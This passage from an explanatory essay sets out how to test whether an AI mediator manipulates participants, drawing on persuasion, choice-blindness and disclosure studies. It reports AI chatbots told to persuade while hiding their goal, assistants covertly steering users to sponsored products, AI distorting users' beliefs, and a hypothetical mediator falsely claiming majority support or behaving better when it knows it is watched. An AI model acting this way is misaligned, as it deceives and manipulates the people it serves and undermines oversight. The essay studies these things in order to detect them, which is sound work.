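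*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The researchers report that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating them when it issued the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports reproducing the results with students in two independent experiments. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, but only replications that include a follow-up can confirm how long it lasts.

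In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the conversations with variations in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. The only variation that substantially reduced the effect was telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This suggests that the lasting change in the 2024 study came from the reasons the AI gave, as the durability argument would predict. But the new experiments measured belief right after the conversation, so they can't show whether the smaller change produced without facts would have faded faster. Comparing how long the two changes last would be one of the most direct tests of the argument.

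In other follow-ups, the change faded more. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar experiment with 1,224 people, 896 of whom returned for the follow-up. The political persuasion studies by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, also included follow-ups.

| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
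|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About all of it |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5–6 weeks | 49% (45–53%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US presidential candidates | Over a month | 34% (23–44%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

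The 49% and 34% figures come from a regression that uses each person's immediate change to predict their change at follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the immediate change lasted in full, and 0 that it vanished. This method is more sensitive than comparing the groups at follow-up, but it doesn't isolate the change that the AI caused.

The method can also give a positive result when the conversation had no effect. Suppose people's real opinions never change and each rating includes some random error. The second rating will still help to predict the third, because both measure the same opinion. If every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.8, the coefficient will be 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44. The simulations that Lin and colleagues used to support the method did not include random error in the first two ratings.

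Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up is therefore safer. When Lin and colleagues did this, about 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, but the remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 16% of their participants had dropped out. Rabb and colleagues found a significant difference between groups in conspiracy beliefs, so their evidence for a lasting effect is stronger.

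The longest follow-up, by Hackenburg and colleagues, also compared groups directly. They reached 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed UK policies with an AI or a human persuader, or had a neutral control chat. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but return rates were similar in the AI and human groups.

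This is also the closest thing to a direct test of the durability argument. The AI's replies were long and almost instant, which may have left people less time to evaluate them than the shorter, slower messages from humans. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster. It kept 14% of its initial size, while the humans' effect kept 5%. But both confidence intervals include values as high as 26%, so we can't tell which effect faded faster.

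People who have understood an argument might also apply it to a new case. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in which an AI challenged conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, after a second attempt, the AI group had about half the odds of the control groups of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new attempt (odds ratio 0.52, 0.31 to 0.84). A similar experiment after the assassination of Charlie Kirk found no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting (−0.5 points, −3.3 to 2.4). The evidence that people apply the reasoning to new cases is therefore mixed.

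In all these studies, people talked to an AI one to one. The comparisons of mediated groups in earlier sections stop at the end of the session, so they can't show how long a shift lasts. Applying a retention figure from the table above to a mediated group would be risky because its members may go on living near one another and arguing about the reservoir, which could reinforce the shift or undo it.

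### Why two measurements are not enough

Suppose the residents' 15-point shift has shrunk to 5 points after four weeks. One possibility is exponential decay, in which the shift loses the same proportion every week:

shift after t weeks = 15 × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time for half the shift to disappear. A fall from 15 points to 5 in four weeks gives h = 4 / log₂ 3 ≈ 2.5 weeks. The same two measurements would also fit a shift in which 5 points are permanent and the other 10 vanish quickly, for example with a half-life of half a week.

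| Weeks since the session | Steady decay | Lasting 5 points plus a brief 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The tester therefore needs to measure at least three times after the session, once immediately and twice later. Measuring at eight weeks would help distinguish the two patterns, but they differ by only about 3 points by then. Even with 2,782 people, Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for AI had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a study of a few hundred residents would probably be too small to detect the difference.

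The figures for political persuasion suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it kept 39% of its size each month, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models.

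The average also doesn't show how individuals changed. If 5 points last, every resident may have kept a third of their shift, or a third of the residents may have kept all of it and the rest none. Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't show the cause. The 10 points that vanished could have come from pressure or from facts that people forgot, and the 5 that lasted could have come from good reasons or from a public promise.

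### Making the test more informative

Asking residents what they remember, as well as what they think, helps to separate these explanations. At each wave, they would rate the cap, then list the reasons they recall for and against it, then answer factual questions about the reservoir. The rating should come first because recalling the reasons might change it.

If a resident has lost her new opinion and forgotten the reasons for it, ordinary forgetting is a good explanation for the loss. It is more suspicious if she remembers the reasons but no longer finds them convincing, since something else may have moved her during the session. The tester could check for forgetting by giving a randomly chosen half of the residents a list of the reasons they had heard and asking everyone to rate the cap again. If support recovered only among those who got the list, forgetting probably caused much of the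 loss. The result is harder to interpret when someone keeps her opinion but forgets the reasons, because people often remember a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it.

The tester could also show some residents the best arguments against their new position before the follow-up. An opinion that lasts only because nobody has challenged it shouldn't count for much. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that corrections reversed false beliefs that an AI had encouraged. But good counterarguments should move reasonable people too, so a fall in support isn't enough to show manipulation. The tester should give the same counterarguments to residents who had earlier heard both sides without the mediator. If support falls much further among the mediated residents, the mediator may have left out the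 other side's case.

Organisers could test for the effects of commitment by randomly assigning some groups to endorse the final statement publicly and others privately. They should also record who has used the mediator again or seen its summary since the session. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people discussing a single topic with an AI over four weeks, shows that researchers can collect several waves of data. But its repeated conversations are better suited to studying continued exposure than decay, because each one may influence people again.

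The control group needs the same follow-ups, because opinions can change on their own. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment, average belief among people who talked to the debunking AI fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and was 70.3 about a month later. On those figures alone, 80% of the fall had lasted. But the researchers estimated that only 49% had, mainly because belief in the control group had also dropped by then. In a small town, mediated residents may also pass on what they learned to neighbours in the control group, which would shrink the gap between the groups even if nobody had changed back.

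An evidence-only group would be especially useful at follow-up. Suppose support rises by 15 points with the mediator and by 9 with the evidence alone, and eight weeks later both groups are 6 points above their starting level. The mediator's extra 6 points have disappeared, while most of the effect of the evidence has lasted. That pattern would fit momentary pressure, although the excitement of a live exchange could also produce it. If the mediated group were still 6 points ahead of the evidence-only group, the mediator's extra influence would have lasted, and the memory questions could help show whether those residents understood the evidence better or had come to believe something false.

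## Do participants stand by the change on reflection?

A change of view can last for months even if the person would not want to keep it. A resident who still supports the cap after eight weeks might be furious to learn that the mediator had left out every farmer's objection. Another might read the same transcript and say that the water figures would have convinced her anyway. To test for reflective endorsement, the tester tells people how their views changed, gives them time to reflect and asks whether they still accept the new view.

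### Why approval might matter

The idea comes from theories of personal autonomy. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes the craving did not move him, while another craves it and is content. Frankfurt thought the contented addict's desire is his own in a way that the reluctant addict's is not. Gerald Dworkin took a similar view of autonomy in the 1970s, but added a condition called procedural independence, which requires that the person's approval not itself come from manipulation or deception.

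John Christman (1991) focused more on how an attitude develops. Roughly, he counts a desire as autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be reflecting rationally, without self-deception or anything impairing her ability to reflect. This account is the most useful to a tester because it suggests showing the resident how her view formed and seeing whether she rejects it. But the account depends on what she would think if she met these requirements for reflection, and what she says after reading a transcript is only evidence of that.

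People can also stand by a change after learning that they were misled. A resident might find out that the mediator exaggerated the drought, decide that the cap is still right and keep her new rating. She has endorsed the conclusion but not the method, so the tester needs to ask about both.

### Could manipulation produce the approval as well?

Suppose that, over several sessions, the mediator convinces a resident that anyone who worries about farm incomes is being selfish. When she later reads the farmers' missing objections, she dismisses them as selfish and stands by her support for the cap. The mediator has changed both her opinion and the standard by which she judges that change.

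Dworkin's condition excludes such cases in theory, but testing for it is circular. The tester must already know that nobody manipulated the resident's approval before using it as evidence that nobody manipulated her. Christman's requirement of unimpaired reflection raises much the same problem.

This problem is more serious when the mediator changes a participant's values than when it only misleads her about facts. If the mediator lied about how many neighbours support the cap, the participant's standards are probably intact, and she can change her mind once she learns the truth. An hour's discussion of one reservoir is unlikely to change anyone's values, but months of daily use might. Endorsement is therefore more reliable for exposing false claims than for judging changes in values. This is unfortunate, because testers can check facts in other ways but have few ways to check values.

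One response is to let the resident's earlier self decide, since the mediator had not yet influenced her. Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Fearing that he will grow conservative, he signs a commitment that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her. Many people sympathise with the young man. However, the resident's earlier self did not know how low the water had fallen, and if earlier selves had a veto, people could never learn anything that those selves would have disliked. But if only the later self decides, a sufficiently thorough manipulator will always pass the test of reflection.

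A partial solution is to ask residents different questions before and after mediation. Beforehand, they could say which methods they would object to, such as leaving out one side's arguments to get an agreement. Afterwards, they would judge the cap itself, and the tester would compare the transcript with the residents' earlier standards. The mediator can't have influenced those standards, since residents set them before it wrote anything, but people can't foresee every trick and may have good reasons to revise their standards later.

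### A review protocol

For the reservoir, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. Before mediation, each resident rates the cap, writes down her reasons and says which methods of influence she would object to. The tester stores her answers where the mediator can't alter them.
2. She rates the cap again straight after mediation.
3. Four weeks later, she rates it a third time, before seeing any record of the session.
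4. The tester shows her the original rating and reasons, the transcript of her exchanges with the mediator, and a list of the relevant arguments that the mediator left out. People from both towns write the list, which also corrects any false claims.
5. After a day or two, she says whether she wants to keep, soften or reverse the change, and gives a final rating.
6. In a separate question, she says whether she objects to how the change came about.

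The request to reflect needs careful wording. Some participants will keep a new view because they hate to admit they were fooled. Others will drop it because a serious-sounding request to reread the transcript suggests to them that something went wrong.

Suppose the average was 40 before mediation, 55 just after it, 52 at the third rating, and 49 after the review. Residents kept 9 of the 15 points. Of the other 6, 3 faded before the review began, and residents gave up 3 during it.

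The 9 points are hard to interpret alone because the review can also persuade people. Its transcript is full of reasons for the cap, and its list may be full of reasons against it. The tester therefore needs a randomly chosen control group that never uses the mediator but gets the same review after the same delay. Each member would see her own original answer, the transcript of a mediated resident who started with a similar rating, and the same list. The table shows three possible results.

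| Control group after the review | Gap from the mediated group's 49 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 points | Reading the material has no net effect, so the points that residents kept depend on having taken part |
| 44 | 5 points | Readers reach part of the new position by themselves |
| 49 | None | Mediated residents end up where readers of the same material do |

A developer should be happiest with the last result, in which any extra influence from the mediator disappears once people have seen what it left out. A gap of 9 points is ambiguous, because taking part may have helped residents understand the arguments, or it may have committed them to a position or changed their standards. A mediator therefore shouldn't automatically score better when residents keep more of the shift. A misleading transcript could also sway the control group, so a second control group should read only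 a balanced set of arguments.

No published trial of an AI mediator appears to include such a review. The best evidence on whether one would work comes from experiments on other kinds of influence.

### Defending answers they never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to test how well people know their own opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a nine-point scale, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. While participants filled in the second page, the back of the clipboard pulled a strip of paper off the first. Two of the statements they had rated now had the opposite meaning, but their ratings had not changed. The researchers then asked them to read out some of their answers and explain them.

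Of these participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed about 31% of the reversals even when their original rating was at the end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing them. Hall and colleagues suggest the charitable reading that people who can see both sides of a hard question are open to change.

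*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, a tablet moved two of each participant's political ratings to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the ratings on the screen, while the other half also had to explain them. In both experiments, people accepted about half the altered ratings.

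A week later, still unaware of the trick, participants rated the same issues again. For the false answers they had accepted, 41% of the new ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side from their original answers. For answers the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept false answers on issues where they were less confident to begin with. A fairer comparison includes the false answers that people corrected, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. On that basis, although nobody had given participants any arguments for the false answers, their attitudes had moved modestly towards them, by about 5 points out of 100 after a week in the first experiment and about 7 in the second.

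If giving reasons strengthens a false view, asking people to explain their answers could entrench the change that the review is supposed to examine. Among the altered answers people accepted, attitudes moved about 10 points further when people had explained the answer. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the altered ones, so the answers they accepted may have been different to start with. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no statistically significant difference to attitudes.

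People may be even less likely to notice a swap when the text is AI-written. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice, sometimes showing them the rejected response as if it were the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Residents who rank a mediator's draft statements are doing a similar task. If an organiser later asks them why they preferred a particular draft, they may well defend one they had ranked last.

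Given these experiments, a resident's reasons for her new view are poor evidence of where it came from, even if they are sincere and fluent. The experiments also show why the tester must keep the original answers. A mediator that falsely told a resident she had "always been open to a cap" would be repeating the experimenters' conjuring trick, and she might believe it.

The experiments don't show how many participants would have kept their new attitude once they knew its cause, because Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after the last rating. Asking participants to rate their attitudes again a few days after the explanation would be a cheap and unusually clean test of Christman's condition, since the researchers know exactly what caused the change.

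### Do people notice an AI's influence?

If people could tell when an AI had influenced them, a review would need much less documentation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 266 people. Some debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began by arguing against their view. The others read a fixed statement of the opposing case. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after a debate with the standard chatbot and 0.75 points after reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position changed more than the participants' did, and the gap between them shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7.

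In Jiang and colleagues' study, participants underestimated how far the AI had moved towards their views. They reported that the gap had closed by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, or 29% of its range, whereas the measured change was 1.8 points on a five-point scale, or 44%. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. The paper concludes that people can't accurately perceive the AI's influence, but the debates hardly moved people's opinions, so the study can't show whether they notice an AI's influence on themselves. It does suggest that residents might not realise how much a mediator was adapting to each of them in private.

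*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), provides more direct evidence. In two experiments with 2,582 people, an AI suggested biased sentence completions as participants wrote about social issues. These included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views moved towards the AI's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, but most were unaware of the bias. A resident who accepts a mediator's rewording of her opinion could also be influenced without noticing, since the words she later endorses look like her own.

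Participants' trust does not show that they were aware of being steered. Parisi and colleagues report higher trust in the charity-allocation experiments under the same conditions in which facilitators steered the money.

### High ratings and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people feel about an AI's influence outside the laboratory. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

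A transcript seldom shows someone's authentic values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had another Claude model rate each conversation. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Signs that the AI had actually distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that it had distorted someone's actions appeared in 0.018%.

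The researchers found no cases of actual distortion in value judgements in this sample. There may have been none, but the circularity objection applies to their method. It relied on users showing some sign of the problem in the same conversation, and people whose standards have changed may see nothing to complain about.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave a thumbs up less often than average when there were signs that the AI had actually distorted their value judgements or actions.

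Anthropic's summary describes this as a reversal between how people feel in the moment and how they feel after acting on the AI's output. The reversal is partly built into the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. Conversations in which people say they regret following the AI's advice will naturally get worse ratings.

In individual cases, some users sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Many of these messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, so it is hard to know whether the senders would have disowned them otherwise. But most users who had adopted conspiracy theories kept believing them. Anthropic stresses that people usually asked for this kind of help. This differs from mediation, where an organiser chooses the AI.

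The false beliefs are a reason to include corrections in the review protocol, because people may never discover an error by reflecting on it. The regretted messages suggest repeating the review once the cap has taken effect, since a farmer may endorse the cap in March and feel differently after living with it for a summer. The tester would then have to separate the farmer's regret about how the mediator persuaded her from her regret about the harvest.

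### What endorsement can support

When people tend to stand by their new views whatever the cause, a rejection is more informative than an endorsement. Suppose, using invented figures, that residents stand by 80% of the changes that came about fairly and 50% of those that came about through manipulation, and that a tester initially gives manipulation a 50% probability. If a resident endorses her change, the likelihood ratio is 80/50 = 1.6 in favour of fair influence, which raises the probability of fair influence to 62%. If she rejects it, the ratio is 50/20 = 2.5 in favour of manipulation, which raises the probability of manipulation to 71%.

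A tester could replace the invented 50% with a measured figure by secretly instructing the mediator in some groups to claim a false majority, then counting how many residents reject the change once they learn of the lie in the review. If hardly anyone did, a high endorsement rate for the ordinary mediator would mean little. Residents would have to consent to possible deception in advance, and the tester would have to explain it fully afterwards. Telling residents about the mediator's methods before they start is a separate experiment.

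After a good result, the developer could say that most residents kept the change and did not object to how it came about, even after seeing their original answers, the transcript and the arguments left out. The developer could not claim that the mediator does not manipulate, but the result would rule out, at least for those residents, influence that works only while people are unaware of it. If a fifth of the residents object, the developer should not dismiss them, because they may have noticed manipulation that the others missed. The tester should ask them which lines of the transcript they object to, and check whether the mediator wrote similar lines to the other residents.

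## Does the influence survive disclosure of the mediator's methods?

A disclosure test compares the mediator's influence on people who have learned its goals and methods with its influence on people who haven't. In the review protocol, residents learn how the mediator influenced them only after it has finished, but a tester could tell them at the start. If support for the cap rises only because residents don't know what the mediator is doing, the rise should shrink or disappear among those who do.

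### The publicity condition

The idea behind the test goes back to Kant, who held that political actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that a principle that passes may still be wrong for some other reason. The condition also applies to principles rather than to every detail of carrying them out. Police who announced the date of a surprise raid on the mafia would ruin it, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and they could openly defend a general policy of surprise raids. Similarly, a mediator can keep one town's fallback offer to itself, provided both towns know that it treats private offers this way.

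John Rawls wanted principles of justice whose success doesn't depend on some citizens being ignorant of them. Sissela Bok turned publicity into a practical test of whether to lie. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* gives a version for counsellors, in which someone tempted to lie should look for a truthful alternative, weigh the moral arguments, and then ask how the public would react if it knew.

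Some philosophers reject the condition. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that secrecy can make an action right that would be wrong in the open, and *Publicity in morality* (2010) replies to a more recent attack on it by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. Sidgwick's argument is hard to use in defence of a mediator, though, because a mediator that secretly exaggerated the drought for everybody's good would be making the decision for the two towns, when its job is to help them make their own.

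*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies a similar idea to AI. If Claude is trying to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or expects the person to be upset on finding out, that is a red flag for manipulation. This heuristic doesn't oblige Claude to volunteer everything, and a company that builds a product on Claude may tell it to keep some information private.

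Bok and Anthropic consider how people would feel about a method, whereas a disclosure test measures whether the method still works once people know about it. The two can differ. Suppose the mediator lists the drought fund first because people tend to pick the first option. A resident who learns this may not mind, but she now reads the whole list, so the order has less effect on her. Another resident may be furious to learn that the mediator is using guilt to persuade him and give in anyway.

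### What to disclose, and when

Organisers can disclose several things about a mediator, and a smaller shift means something different in each case.

| Disclosure | At the reservoir | What a smaller shift would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | An AI system writes the drafts | Residents trust AI less than they trust whoever they thought was writing |
| Its goal | The developer trained it to produce statements that most people endorse | Residents had taken it for a disinterested party |
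| Who pays | A water company funds the sessions | Residents suspect a bias towards the company |
| Its techniques | It puts points of agreement first and reports how many people in the other town support the cap | The techniques work better on people who don't know about them |

The timing of disclosure also matters. Residents who learn about a technique beforehand can watch for it. A banner during the session keeps the information in view, though it may also distract them. Disclosure afterwards cannot prevent the influence, but it can show whether the influence is reversible.

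For the main test, suppose the tester randomly assigns groups to one of three notices before mediation. The figures are invented.

| Notice | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None | 15 points |
| A neutral notice of equal length, about how the organisers store data | 12 points |
| Full disclosure of the mediator's goal, funding and techniques | 6 points |

Disclosing the mediator's methods reduced the shift by 12 − 6 = 6 points, or half the shift among residents who read the neutral notice about data storage. The full 9-point drop from 15 to 6 overstates the effect of disclosure, because 3 of those points also vanished among residents who read only the neutral notice. Any official-looking notice may make people a little warier or more tired.

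If the shift had stayed at 12 points, it probably wouldn't have depended on residents not knowing what the notice disclosed. The mediator could still have been using methods that the notice left out, or methods that work even on people who know about them.

The tester should give everyone in a group the same notice, because residents talk to each other. The tester should also hide from the mediator which notice a group has read, or it might behave better with residents who know what to look for.

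### Labels that identify the author as an AI

Most recent research covers the first row of the table of disclosures. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

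The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, support rose 1.04 points less than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than with no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label didn't clearly reduce the messages' influence.

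This experiment comes close to testing Sætra's suspicion that people examine a machine's statements less critically. The result counts against it, at least for short, one-sided messages on topics that few people have strong views about. The result might differ for a statement that claims to represent the reader's own group.

People seem more willing to listen to an AI. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read arguments against their own position. Those who believed an AI had written the arguments were more open to them, more willing to share them and look for more, and showed less animosity towards the other side. Participants regarded AI as better informed than people, less biased and less intent on persuading anyone. That last belief could be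 badly wrong about a particular mediator, and an AI label would not correct it.

Other people may listen less. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes participants in the 2024 conspiracy-theory experiments who dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who complained that it "can't distinguish nuance". If a label makes some people less wary and others more so, it could matter to many individuals and still have an average effect near zero. Gallegos and colleagues checked whether responses to the labels differed by age, education, party, prior knowledge and experience with AI. Only age made a significant difference, with older people responding less well to the AI label than to the human one.

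AI labels don't necessarily help people tell correct information from misinformation. The Debrief reports on research in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible.

None of this tests disclosure of the mediator's methods. Even if participants knew that an algorithm wrote the Habermas Machine's statements, they couldn't have told from that whether the statements left out anyone's best argument. A mediator could be labeled as AI throughout a session and still falsely claim that most participants support a position.

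### Disclosing the goal and the instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with something closer to full disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot was told to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

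About a third of participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card and a banner stating that they were talking to an AI. For the rest, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions (including the order to hide its goal) and the kinds of evidence it would use. The researchers didn't tell the chatbot which group a participant was in, so it couldn't adapt.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. After statistical adjustment, the fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (4.4 to 9.3). The label alone had no effect because 98–99% of people in every group already knew they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

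The drop doesn't show that half the chatbot's influence was manipulative, though a developer whose mediator lost that much influence in this way would need to explain why. The fuller card was much longer than the AI label, and there was no neutral card of the same length, so some of the drop may have come from having to read more text. The fuller card also disclosed several things at once, including that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious of whatever it said next.

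People also have good reason to discount an advocate's arguments. If a neutral party lists five facts in favour of a cap, there are probably few strong facts against it. An advocate would list the same five even if there were many, so the list is weaker evidence coming from an advocate (its likelihood ratio is closer to 1). People who read the fuller card may have been making this correction, in which case those who didn't read it had trusted the chatbot too much.

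People may trust an AI mediator's summaries too much because they expect a mediator to be impartial. If the shift in residents' views shrinks when they learn that the developer trained the mediator to maximise agreement, they had probably been treating its summaries as more disinterested than they were. This would be a problem even if every sentence in the summaries was true.

Participants who saw the fuller card also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, although the chatbot had the same instructions for everyone. So ratings of manipulation depend partly on what people know about a system. Ratings of persuasiveness can also mislead. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning midway through the session that it had been secretly adapting to their physiological signals, but the direction in which their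 attitudes moved didn't clearly change. Everyone learned this at the same point, so the lower ratings might have come from the order of events rather than the disclosure.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. In the EU, all three reservoir groups would therefore have to know that the mediator is an AI, and only the rest of the notice could vary between groups.

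The test needs a large sample. With about 500 participants in each arm, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could measure the effect of disclosure to within about 2.4 points. For groups of five, the within-group correlation of 0.3 used earlier gives a design effect of 2.2, so the same precision would take about 1,100 residents in each of the three arms, or 3,300 in all.

### Why a warning can weaken an honest argument

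Psychologists were studying warnings about persuasion decades before chatbots existed. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined 17 studies in which some people were warned before receiving a message that opposed their views. The warned people moved less than people who received the same message without a warning, by 0.38 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.48), which would be about 10 points on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's scale.

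Some influence may have survived the warnings. Seven studies included a control group that received neither a warning nor a message. In those studies, people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than the control group did. But when Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between the studies, the interval for this effect included zero (−0.15 to 0.61).

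Warnings may weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, which is a problem for a disclosure test. People may resist a message out of reactance, the resentment they feel when someone tries to limit their freedom to make up their own minds. They may also think up objections while they take in the message. They can react in either way even when the message isn't misleading. Wood and Quinn found no significant evidence that argument strength affected how well a warning worked, although 17 studies isn't many for detecting such a pattern.

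Warnings also tend to produce more resistance when people have more at stake, as they did in five of the six experiments in the review that varied this. In one, by Petty and Cacioppo (1979), a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the issue affected participants directly and by 0.17 when it didn't, though each high-stakes group had only about 20 people. Farmers whose water the cap would restrict have a great deal at stake, so a wholly honest mediator could fail the test with them because the notice made it sound dishonest.

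The tester can estimate this effect by adding two evidence-only groups, which read a paper document. One group gets the neutral notice, and the other gets the full disclosure, adapted to describe how the organisers compiled the document and what they hoped it would achieve. The figures are again invented.

| | Shift with neutral notice | Shift with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 12 | 6 |
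| Paper document, first possible result | 8 | 4 |
| Paper document, second possible result | 8 | 7 |

In the first case, disclosure halves the influence of both the document and the mediator, so general suspicion is a good explanation for both drops. In the second, the document loses only an eighth of its influence, so something about how the mediator presented the material seems to have worked much better on people who didn't know about it.

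The forewarning studies also suggest that residents should give their first rating before they read the notice. When researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. When the warning named an expert as the source, the figure was 0.71. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. If residents first rated the cap after reading the notice, some might already have moved towards it. The measured shift during mediation would then be smaller, and the tester would wrongly attribute this to a loss of influence.

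### Influence that works in the open

Disclosure can also leave steering largely intact. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". When an ordinary search page ranked these books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when an AI assistant had instructions to promote them.

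The researchers warned another group that the assistant would promote some books, and marked those books with a "Sponsored" label. In that group, 55.5% still chose a promoted book. The drop of 5.7 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no drop or with one of about 12 points. If steering is measured as the excess over the 20% expected by chance, disclosure removed about 14% of it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure removed about half.

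Inattention may be part of the reason. The group with the warning and labels averaged only 35.1% on a measure of how accurately people could name the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the assistant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, kept their card on the screen for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of the AI-label group later recalled the label. Residents who click through a council's consent page are likely to take in much less.

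A short quiz would show whether residents understood the notice. The main comparison should still include residents who fail the quiz, because people who read notices carefully may also be harder to persuade.

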